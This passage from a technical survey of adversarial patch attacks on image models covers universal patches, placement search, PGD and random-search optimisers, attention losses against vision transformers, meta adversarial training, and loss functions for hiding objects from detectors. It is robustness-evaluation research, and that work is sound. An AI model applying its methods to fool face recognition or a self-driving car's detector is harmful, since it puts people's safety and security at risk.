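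A patch with a lower average loss can also have a lower success rate. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.45 on every draw, while the true label gets 0.50. Another gives the target 0.99 on half the draws and 0.01 on the other half. The first has an average loss of 0.80 and never succeeds. The second has an average loss of 2.31 and succeeds half the time, yet minimizing the average loss favors the first. This objective puts too much weight on difficult images, whereas the untargeted attacker in the earlier example neglected them.

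To test the method, Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They compared four things to paste into a photograph:

- a patch made for one model and tested on that model
- a patch made for all five models together, scored by its average success across them
- a patch made for four of the models and tested on the fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control

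For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 random test images. All the optimised patches were far more effective than the control, a picture of a real toaster. The control matters because a large enough picture of a toaster will also make a classifier answer "toaster", and a targeted attack has to do better than that. With 400 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

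Brown and colleagues note that their patches have to be much larger than those for a single image. They cite an attack that fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, or 0.1% of the image. But that attack was also untargeted, chose the pixel's position separately for each image and had full access to the model. Because the two attacks differ in four conditions, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra size is needed to make one patch work on many images.

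### The defender's view

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, measure a model by the damage the best universal patch can do to it. In the notation used here, their universal adversarial risk is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{uni}}(f) = \max_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(A_r(x,p)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The attacker wants this number to be high, and the defender wants a model that keeps it low. Because the maximum is taken outside the average, the attacker must choose the patch's content once, before the image and position are drawn at random.

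A low universal risk means that no single patch does much harm on average. A patch made for one image may still succeed, and a universal patch may succeed every time at one particular position. However, a model with a low loss against image-specific patches at all positions must also have a low universal risk for patches of the same size.

Even this weaker attacker can defeat an undefended model if the patch is big enough. Metzen and colleagues tested universal patches of 24×24 pixels at random positions on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64×64, so each patch covered 14% of the image. The accuracy of a normally trained classifier fell from 55% to 2% under the strongest of their four attacks.

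### Ready-made patches and what a transfer test can show

A patch can also be optimized against several models at once. Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch by summing the loss over three classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and averaging over images and transformations. They made ten patches of 50×50 pixels, with target classes such as "banana", "plate" and "electric guitar". They trained each patch on only 20 images, each from a different class. During training, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre.

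To test a new model, a researcher applies the finished patches to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with fresh random rotations and shifts. This gives 50,000 images and requires no optimisation. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models this way. The table shows the results for seven of them, in per cent.

| Model | Helped make the patches | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
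| AlexNet | yes | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacked images | no | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 |

ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet are equally accurate on clean images, but the patches lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 41 percentage points and GoogLeNet's by 23. This is probably because the patches were made for ResNet-18, and the table gives no evidence that GoogLeNet would do better against patches made for GoogLeNet. The patches also affect GoogLeNet more than the last column suggests. The target is among its five most likely labels for 32.6% of the images, so the patch often raises the target's score without making it the top label.

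A model that fails this transfer test is vulnerable, because the patches belong to the perturbation set, but a pass shows only that ten particular patches, made for other models, didn't work. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the best attack. Pintor and colleagues likewise call the test approximate and preliminary, and recommend attacking the model directly for a more accurate result.

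Rankings can also mislead, because a model that resembles one of the three original networks will probably look worse than an unusual one, regardless of which is more robust. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches, which provide a useful baseline. Models' accuracy on images with random patches was almost linearly related to their clean accuracy. The relation was looser for optimised patches, which suggests that they do more than cover part of the image.

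Patches may transfer less well outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues tested their printed sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app that they hadn't used to make the sticker. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Four rules for placing a patch

The question of who chooses last also applies to position. Take a patch with fixed content, and let $s(x,l)$ be 1 if it fools the model on image $x$ at position $l$, and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate depends on the placement rule:

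| Placement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand at $l_0$ | $\mathbb{E}_x[s(x,l_0)]$ |
| Random | $\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_l[s(x,l)]$ |
| Searched for each image, over the positions tried, $L_x$ | $\mathbb{E}_x[\max_{l\in L_x} s(x,l)]$ |
| Worst case over all positions | $\mathbb{E}_x[\max_{l} s(x,l)]$ |

The worst case is always at least as strong as the other three. A search gets closer to it as the attacker tries more positions. Fixed and random placement have no set order, because everything depends on how the attacker picked $l_0$. The best fixed position can't be worse than a random one, since the highest of several numbers is never below their average:

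$$\mathbb{E}_l\,\mathbb{E}_x[s(x,l)] \;\le\; \max_l\,\mathbb{E}_x[s(x,l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_l s(x,l)\big]$$

Many papers fix the patch in a corner for convenience, though a corner may be one of the least effective places for an attacker. An attacker is stronger under all four placement rules if they can also remake the patch's content once they know its position.

A patch can have a low average success rate across positions and still succeed at the worst-case one. If a 32×32 patch fools the model at exactly one of its 37,249 possible positions on each 224×224 image, random placement succeeds 0.003% of the time and worst-case placement succeeds 100% of the time. The gap is smaller in the MNIST results of McCoyd and colleagues, with 3.5% for random positions and 45% for the best ones.

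With repeated attempts, random placement quickly becomes almost as effective as worst-case placement. Suppose a patch works at 1% of the positions on every image. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent random tries is $1-0.99^n$, which is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Random placement is therefore a reasonable model of an attacker who has a single attempt and no control over the position, but a poor model of one who can upload the same picture many times.

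### Searching for a position while making the patch

Rao and colleagues optimise the patch's content and position together. After each update to the pixels, their attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the model's loss most, or leaves the patch in place if none raises it. A version that needs less computation tries one random direction per step. The patch may not touch the central 10×10 pixels, so that it doesn't just cover the object. This leaves 336 of the 625 positions for an 8×8 patch on a 32×32 image.

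The table compares the percentage of German traffic sign images that an ordinary model gets wrong with the percentage for a model trained against patches in a single fixed position near the top left corner.

| Model | Same fixed position | Random | Search, one direction | Search, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Trained against the fixed position | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |

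The second model would seem nearly perfect if it were tested only with the patch at the fixed position, since its error on clean images is already 2.1%. Moving the patch raises the error to more than 85%.

Every figure in the table counts an image as lost if any of 33 attempts succeeded. In the "random" column, each attempt starts from a new random position, so the attack is effectively a search over positions. If a single attempt succeeded only 9% of the time, at least one of 33 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The small increase from 95.4% to 98.8% therefore doesn't mean that position hardly matters once it varies. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model's error was at least 99.9% under every rule, so placement could make no visible difference there.

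Fendley and colleagues found that placing patches on the image region that most influenced the model's output worked no better than placing them at random. They had expected a patch there to hide the best evidence for the true label and to have a stronger effect on the output. In general, patches worked best when the placement rule was the same in testing as in optimisation. These results don't conflict with the worst-case argument, because the most influential region is only a guess at the worst position, and a patch optimised for random positions may gain nothing from being placed there.

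### PatchMap: trying every position

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson, 2025) tests patch locations exhaustively instead of guessing. Its dataset, PatchMap, uses the "plate" and "electric guitar" patches from ImageNet-Patch at side lengths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. Kimhi and colleagues moved each patch across 2,000 photographs of 224×224 pixels in steps of two pixels and recorded ResNet-50's prediction at each position. The full grid has 12,544 positions, which gives 150.5 million placements across all photographs, patches and sizes, but they skipped those where the patch would extend beyond the frame. Their earlier preprint gave the scale as 50,000 photographs and ten patches, but the comparison table in the journal version has the smaller numbers.

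They also compared three quick placement rules that need no access to the attacked model. The fixed rule takes the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The guided rule uses a segmentation model to estimate which pixels belong to an object, then puts the patch where it covers the most object pixels. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 as a percentage of the images that the model classified correctly without a patch.

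| Patch | Fixed | Random | Guided | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 32 | 39 | 46 | 84 |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 27 | 32 | 36 | 94 |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 15 | 19 | 21 | 79 |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 16 | 19 | 22 | 82 |

Going from random to worst-case placement more than doubles the success rate of the large patches and quadruples that of the smaller ones. At 50 pixels, the plate has the higher success rate under random placement, but the guitar has the higher rate under worst-case placement. A benchmark with random placement would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for an attacker who can choose the position.

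Kimhi and colleagues describe the whole range between these extremes with one curve. For each fraction $q$, it gives the share of images on which the patch works at more than a fraction $q$ of the positions. Its value at $q=0$ is the worst-case success rate. The area under it is the average fraction of successful positions per image, which equals the success rate for random placement. The guitar has the higher worst-case rate, but its curve falls below the plate's at a $q$ of about 0.4, and the plate works at nearly all positions on more images.

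Even the 10-pixel patches, which cover 0.2% of the photograph, succeeded in at least one position on 69% (plate) and 71% (guitar) of the images. Any wrong label counts as a success, so trying thousands of positions will pick up every photograph that the model was already close to misclassifying. A larger patch can also succeed by hiding the object. Kimhi and colleagues don't report the same sweep with a plain grey square, which would show how much the adversarial content adds. Their worst-case figures for the 50-pixel patches are identical to those from a preliminary test on 50 photographs, so they may rest on fewer images than the size of the dataset suggests.

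### DOPatch: searching for a region

A fatal position is of little use to someone with a sticker if missing it by a few millimetres ruins the attack. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, therefore look for regions. Their method, DOPatch, keeps the content fixed, usually as a cartoon sticker, and optimises a probability distribution $\pi$ over positions and rotations for each image:

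$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi}\big[J\big(f(A_l(x,p))\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $l$ includes the rotation, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best $\pi$ would put all its weight on the single most effective position, since an average over positions can't be better than the best one. The entropy term favors distributions that cover a whole area where the sticker works.

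The approach relies on successful positions clustering in a few areas, which Wei and colleagues found when they tried a grid of positions on 100 face photographs. The areas overlapped between face-recognition models, although the single best position differed. An attacker can therefore learn the areas on one model and then adjust them with queries to another.

On ImageNet, they learned the distributions on Inception v3 and attacked other classifiers with 1,000 photographs:

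| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.9 | 22.5 | 191 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.8 | 27.5 | 245 |
| CLIP | 67.3 | 39.1 | 360 |
| Swin-T | 78.9 | 54.3 | 663 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 884 |

The attacker never changed the sticker's pixels. A perturbation set that allows only one patch content can still be dangerous if the attacker controls the position. However, the ImageNet comparison doesn't include random placement, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from searching for a position and how much any sticker of that size would have caused.

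In face-recognition tests on the model ArcFace, Wei and colleagues' search succeeded 53.2% of the time with an average of 571 queries, compared with 43.7% and 1,743 queries for an older method that looks for a single position. Using the centre of the learned distribution without any queries worked only 12.7% of the time, so areas learned from another model are a good starting point for a search but a weak attack by themselves. The results on a second model, FaceNet, look better (83.0% against 42.2%), but the distributions had been learned on FaceNet itself.

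They also put real stickers on a volunteer's face at the positions the search had found. The attack succeeded in 85% of tests with the face straight on and in 57% with it turned 30 degrees to the side. Since the stickers were placed by hand, the attack probably didn't depend on hitting one exact pixel.

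## Optimising a patch, and why a failed attack proves little

The formal attack is a minimum over $S$, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. An attacker has to search for it, so the result depends on how good the search is. With white-box access, the usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent on the patch

Take one image and one fixed mask. The attacker fills the patch with starting values $p^{(0)}$, often random numbers between 0 and 1, pastes it into the image, runs the model and computes the loss $J$. Backpropagation then gives the gradient for every value in the patch. The attacker moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the result to $[0,1]$, and repeats:

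$$p^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(p^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_p J(f(A(x,p^{(k)},m)))\big)\Big)$$

The clipping is the "projection" in the name, because it replaces a patch outside the allowed set with the nearest one inside. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves equally far. With $\alpha = 8/255$, or about 0.031, three patch values might change like this:

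| Value before | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 0.500 | 0.00002 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 0.990 | −1.2 | 1.021 | 1.000 |

If the loss were linear, this step would be the best possible change of at most $\alpha$ per value. Taking the sign also removes the difference in gradient length between the probability losses and cross-entropy, so on a single image both produce the same step unless the shorter gradient rounds to zero.

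For their universal patches, Metzen and colleagues averaged the gradients over 64 images per step and took 2,500 steps.

The number and size of the steps limit how much of $S$ the search can reach. SecML-Torch's *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for a software library, starts from the original pixels around a car's number plate and takes 10 steps of 0.01, so no value can move by more than 0.1, although the stated limit is $\epsilon = 0.8$. This was enough to fool the model on the tutorial's single photograph. If the attack had failed, that would have been almost no evidence about whether changes of up to 0.8 could fool the model.

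### Choosing the mask, and searching without gradients

PGD changes the patch's content smoothly, but a patch aligned to whole pixels can only jump between positions. The gradient for the mask doesn't help much, because following it would make some pixels partly transparent and break up the square. The attacker therefore needs a separate search over masks. Running 250 steps of PGD at all 37,249 positions of a 32×32 patch would take about 9.3 million forward and backward passes for one image, so most attacks try only some positions. Rao and colleagues' attack, for example, shifts the patch two pixels at a time.

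Random search can optimise a patch's position and content together, and it needs only the model's scores. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for patches called Patch-RS, one of the attacks in the comparison with STROKE. It starts with a patch made of randomly placed squares whose colour channels are each 0 or 1. Each iteration proposes one change, either a nearby position for the patch or a new colour for a square inside it. The attack runs the model on the changed image and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The moves and the squares shrink over time, and the last iterations change one colour channel at a time.

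Croce and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images and compared it with Rao and colleagues' attack, once with true gradients and once with gradients estimated from queries. The score-only attacks could make 10,000 queries per image when untargeted and 50,000 when targeted. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Untargeted, 20×20, VGG | Untargeted, 20×20, ResNet | Targeted, 40×40, VGG | Targeted, 40×40, ResNet |
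|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 87.8 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| Rao and colleagues, estimated gradients | 55.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| Rao and colleagues, true gradients | 98.3 | 82.2 | 99.4 | 94.8 |

Patch-RS performs almost as well as the white-box attack on ResNet in the untargeted test but much worse in the targeted one. In the untargeted test on VGG, it needed a median of 429 queries but a mean of 2,160, so a minority of difficult images accounted for most of the queries.

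The strongest optimiser depends on $S$, and it is not always gradient-based. When the attacker could change any 50 pixels of the image, random search made VGG misclassify 98.2% of the images, compared with 87.0% for the better of two white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues explain that gradient methods suit continuous sets, whereas choosing 50 pixels out of 50,176 is a discrete problem.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

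Suppose an attack on image $x$ returns the pair $(\hat p,\hat m)$. This pair is one member of $S$, so its loss can't be lower than the minimum:

$$J\big(f(A(x,\hat p,\hat m))\big) \;\ge\; \min_{(p,m)\in S} J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big)$$

The same argument applies to accuracy. For $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(A(x_i,\hat p_i,\hat m_i)) = y_i\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{(p,m)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(A(x_i,p,m)) = y_i\big]$$

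The left side is the robust accuracy a researcher measures, and the right side is the true robust accuracy on those images under the same threat model. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust on that image, since anyone can run the model on the patched image and check. A failed attack shows only that this search didn't find a working patch. To bound the true robust accuracy from below, a researcher needs a proof that covers all of $S$.

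Running several attacks tightens the bound. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 40%, but together they show that the true figure is 0%. Combining attacks this way works only if the attacker can make a separate patch for each image. A universal attacker must use one patch for every image, so the evaluator must compute the model's accuracy over all the images for each patch and take the lowest.

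### From 49.8% to 0.1% with the same patch

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of how loose the bound can be. They ran untargeted attacks on several classifiers with a 16×16 patch fixed in the top left corner, using a separate patch for each of the 1,000 ImageNet images. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224×224 image, but only 0.17% of the input to the models marked 384, which take 384×384 images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

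| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Random search (Patch-RS) | 70.8 | 49.8 | 65.9 | 57.3 | 71.2 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| The same with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| The same with momentum and attention loss | – | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one, so the search is less likely to swing back and forth. All the PGD attacks took 250 steps, with a step size that started at 8/255 and gradually shrank.

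A stronger attack reduced ViT-B's measured accuracy with a 16×16 patch from 49.8% to 0.1%, although neither the model nor the patch size changed. The weaker attack had made this patch look about as harmless as an 8×8 patch, which has a quarter of the area and left ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy under the strongest attack.

The optimiser can also change which model appears more robust. DeiT-B-384 appears slightly more robust than ResNet-50 under plain PGD, but less robust once both attacks use momentum. The order reverses again when the patch moves to the centre of the image, where accuracy under the same attack falls to 31.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.3% for DeiT-B-384.

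### The attention loss

ViT-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers. They split the image into squares, here 16×16 pixels each, and turn each square into a vector called a token. The patch covers exactly one square. An extra class token gathers information from the other tokens, and the model uses it to predict the label.

Tokens exchange information in attention layers. Each token $j$ has a query vector $Q_j$, a key vector $K_j$ and a value vector $V_j$. The layer computes a score $B_{ji}$ for every query and key, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

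$$B_{ji} = \frac{Q_j\cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_{ji} = \frac{\exp(B_{ji})}{\sum_l \exp(B_{jl})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i w_{ji}V_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. The patch's token $i^*$ can affect the other tokens through its value, which determines what it contributes, and through its key, which determines how much weight it gets.

Cross-entropy gives a weak gradient through the attention weights because softmax flattens out. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $w_{ji}(1-w_{ji})$, which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. If a query has only two keys, with scores of 10 for the object and 0 for the patch, the patch's weight is 0.000045. Raising the patch's score to 12 would give it a weight of 0.88, enough to dominate the query, but extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives an increase of only 0.0005.

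Lovisotto and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in trained transformers and found that, in most of the layers they examined, the part that passes through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the part that treats those weights as fixed. PGD with cross-entropy therefore mostly optimises the patch's value and does little to optimise its key.

Their remedy, Attention-Fool, adds a loss on the scores before softmax. For one layer with $n$ tokens, the version to minimise is

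$$J_{\mathrm{att}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j B_{ji^*}$$

Minimising this loss raises the average score that all queries give to the patch's key. The derivative with respect to each of these scores is $-1/n$, however small the attention weight. A variant that uses only the class token's query produced the last row of the table. The attacker minimises the attention loss together with the untargeted cross-entropy loss, because attention on the patch doesn't by itself guarantee a wrong label.

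A transformer has many layers, each with several sets of queries and keys called heads. Lovisotto and colleagues scale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, then combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum\exp$, which favours large effects in a few heads over small effects in all of them. With the all-queries loss, replacing the smooth maximum with an ordinary one raised ViT-B's measured accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 45.5%. Leaving out the scaling raised it to 81.6%, close to the 85.0% on clean images. A researcher who had made either choice could have concluded that the idea doesn't work.

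Patch-Fool, a related attack from the same period, applies its loss to the weights after softmax, where the small derivative remains. In the same test, this loss left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, so it was less effective than cross-entropy with momentum.

The attention loss doesn't always help. Adding the all-queries version to PGD with momentum raised DeiT-B's measured accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. In targeted attacks, the gains were small and inconsistent. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses, because the targeted cross-entropy can't fall below zero while the untargeted one has no lower limit.

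### Later attacks on transformers

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports that a simple greedy attack makes both transformers and ResNets look less robust to patches than earlier papers had found. It also compares patches aligned with a single token to patches that straddle four. On the small transformer DeiT-S, the aligned patches reached much higher losses, but robust accuracy was 0% for both.

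A year later, Shao (2023) wrote in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that all earlier patch attacks on transformers relied on perfect alignment with the tokens. The DeiT-S result contradicts this for patches made for a single image. Shao's task was harder, since one targeted patch had to work on many images at any position. Shao trained a generator network to produce the patch instead of optimising the pixels directly.

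Transformers still differ widely in how they respond to the same attack. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) used techniques developed for convolutional networks against four transformers trained to tell whether an image shows a person. Success rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%. They attribute the spread largely to how the models were pre-trained. That may be right, but the 40% model could also have a weakness that these techniques exploit poorly, just as plain cross-entropy exploited ViT-B's weakness poorly.

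Later work supports the advice to put the loss before softmax. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) do this in an attack that makes small changes to the whole image, and confirm that the weights after softmax are a poor target. They also note that in deformable attention, a newer design, each query reads only a few sampled locations, so no single token can capture all the queries. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) gets around this limit with several cooperating patches, and its attacks work best when they combine attention losses with the model's own loss.

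Defences have started to build on these findings. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes patches as hijacking attention by inflating the weight on their own token. But a patch can succeed in other ways. Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most influence a model's output, and found that the strongest region didn't overlap the patch in about 70% of their invisible-patch images. Grad-CAM doesn't measure attention weights directly, so this result suggests, but doesn't establish, that defences that look for a hijacked token might miss some patches.

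### When a defence makes the search harder

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while optimising the patch. Dutta and Zhang tested six defences without adapting to them. They made the patches against the undefended model, then passed the finished images through each defence. Their attack was still the only one that got past all six, so a test with any one of the older attacks would have overrated at least one defence.

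*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. They bypassed SAC easily, but PAD resisted them. The paper also reports that DIFFender is less susceptible than NutNet because DIFFender's randomness makes adaptive attacks harder to train.

That last result is hard to interpret because randomness may either leave fewer patches that work or only make them harder to find. In the second case, the measured robustness rises but the true robustness stays the same. Two ways to check for this are trying an attack that needs no gradients and averaging the gradient over many runs of the defence.

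### Starting points and meta adversarial training

PGD can also fail because of its starting patch, $p^{(0)}$. It lowers the objective step by step from there and may stop at a local minimum, a patch that no small change improves even though a very different patch would do better.

Some experiments suggest that the starting patch hardly matters. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) compared black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise as starting patches against an object detector and found no clear advantage for any. Ten runs that differed only in their random seed varied in attack success by up to 3.75%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports that four seeds gave similar results. However, all five starting patches in the 2022 comparison were plain colours or noise, and agreement among similar starts doesn't rule out better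 patches that none of them reached.

Metzen and colleagues showed how misleading such agreement can be when they attacked Tiny ImageNet models trained to resist patches, again with 24×24 universal patches. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, takes a lot of computation for universal patches because each one takes many steps to make and the best patch changes whenever the model does.

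Universal adversarial training, an earlier method, saves time by keeping a single patch and improving it by one gradient step for each batch of training images. Metzen and colleagues' alternative, meta adversarial training, keeps 1,000 patches, which start as shrunken training images. Each has its own target class and step size, so that they don't all converge on the same weakness. For each training image, the method works as follows:

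1. It draws a handful of stored patches at random and picks the one with the highest loss for the model.
2. It improves that patch with five steps of gradient descent towards its target class.
3. It trains the model on the image with the improved patch.
4. It moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

The stored patches thus become good starting points, so a few steps are enough to make a strong attack on the current model. Training took about two days on one graphics processor, only an hour more than ordinary adversarial training.

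Metzen and colleagues then attacked the finished models in four ways. The first attack started from random values, and the second from training images cropped or shrunk to the patch size. The third removed fine detail from the patch with a low-frequency filter, and the fourth started from patches that had worked earlier in the model's training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

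| Training | Clean | Random start | Image start | Low-frequency | Earlier patches | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| Universal adversarial | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Meta adversarial, random starts in training | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
| Meta adversarial, full version | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |

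With random starts alone, the model trained with universal adversarial training has 41% accuracy, compared with 3% for the standard model. With image starts, its accuracy is 9%. It had apparently learned to resist the patches that PGD finds from random values, the same kind of start used in its training, but many other patches still worked. Meta adversarial training has a milder form of this weakness when its stored patches start from random values.

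The low-frequency attack's filter forbids many patches, so an optimal attacker would gain nothing from it. Yet against meta adversarial training with random starts, the filtered attack lowered measured accuracy to 26%, compared with 56% for the unfiltered attack. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the filter makes the optimisation better behaved.

The step size mattered too. For each type of attack on each model, they tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum and kept the lowest accuracy. Only a few combinations, from a random start, greatly reduced the accuracy of the model trained with ordinary adversarial training, so a single badly chosen setting would have made that model look robust.

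To check whether the full version merely had uninformative gradients, they also attacked it with Patch-RS. Accuracy was 56.9%, higher than the 53% with PGD, so random search found no weakness that PGD had missed. The 53% is only an upper bound, but it has been tested against a much more varied set of attacks than the 41% was.

### What to report with a robustness figure

A robust accuracy therefore means little without the perturbation set $S$, the loss $J$, the optimiser, its budget and its starting points. For the strongest ViT-B result and the full version of meta adversarial training, the details are:

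| | ViT-B | Meta adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Measured robust accuracy | 0.1% | 53% |
| $S$ | one 16×16 patch, top left, any content | one 24×24 universal patch, random position, any content |
| $J$ | cross-entropy and attention loss | cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | PGD with momentum | PGD with and without momentum or a low-frequency filter |
| Budget | 250 steps per image | 2,500 steps on batches of 64, with 21 settings |
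| Starting points | random values | random values, training images, earlier patches |

A low robust accuracy needs less supporting evidence than a high one, because an attack only sets an upper bound on the true value. Whatever the flaws of the attack on ViT-B, the model's true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is between 0% and 0.1%. For meta adversarial training, the attacks rule out only values above 53%. Running the same attack for longer stops helping once the search is stuck in a local minimum, because it will keep returning the same high accuracy.

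## Goals for detectors, segmentation models and robot controllers

A patch overwrites pixels in the same way for any model that takes an image as input. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), a defence for classifiers that can return several labels at once, describes the attacker's images with the usual replacement formula, except that its mask is 0 under the patch and 1 elsewhere. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the camera image of a robot arm. The perturbation set $S$ and the operator $A$ therefore also apply to these models.

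The attacker's goal depends on what the model outputs. A classifier returns one label, so any label other than the correct one is wrong. A detector returns a list of boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a robot controller returns a movement. Each of these outputs can be wrong in several ways, and an attacker may want only one of them.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

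An object detector produces many candidate boxes. For candidate $i$, it gives a position $b_i$ and a probability $q_{i,c}$ for each class $c$. Many detectors include a "background" class, written $\varnothing$ here, for boxes that contain no object. The detector outputs the candidates whose probability for some object class passes a threshold.

A patch can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong label. The targeted cross-entropy loss for classifiers can be adapted to all three goals:

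| Goal | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| Hide an object | $-\sum_{i\in I}\log q_{i,\varnothing}$ |
| Invent an object of class $t$ at position $b^*$ | $-\log q_{i,t}+\lambda\,\lVert b_i-b^*\rVert_1$ |
| Change an object's label to $t$ | $-\sum_{i\in I}\log q_{i,t}$ |

The set $I$ contains the candidates that cover the object. To hide every object in the scene, the attacker adds every candidate to $I$. The loss for an invented object uses a single candidate, and $\lambda$ sets how much its position matters.

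Suppose the box around a car has probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.06 for background and 0.04 for bus. An untargeted loss lowers the car probability but doesn't determine which class gains it. The car disappears from the output if background gains it, but if bus does, the detector still reports a large vehicle in the right place, and a self-driving car would probably brake for it. An attacker who wants a collision therefore needs the hiding loss.

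The sum over $I$ is there because detectors often propose several boxes for one object. Many detectors keep the box with the highest score and discard the others as duplicates. If three boxes on a car have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and a patch lowers only the first to 0.1, the detector reports the second box instead. The patch hides the car only if all three scores end up below the threshold.

### A patch in the corner of the image

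Hiding is a targeted attack whose target is the background class. Lovisotto and colleagues used this attack on DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. They placed a 64×64-pixel patch near the top left corner of each of 100 MS-COCO photographs, covering less than 0.64% of the image. The table shows mAP on a scale from 0 to 100. R50 and R101 are versions of DETR with convolutional networks of 50 and 101 layers.

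| Detector | No patch | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| R50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| R101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

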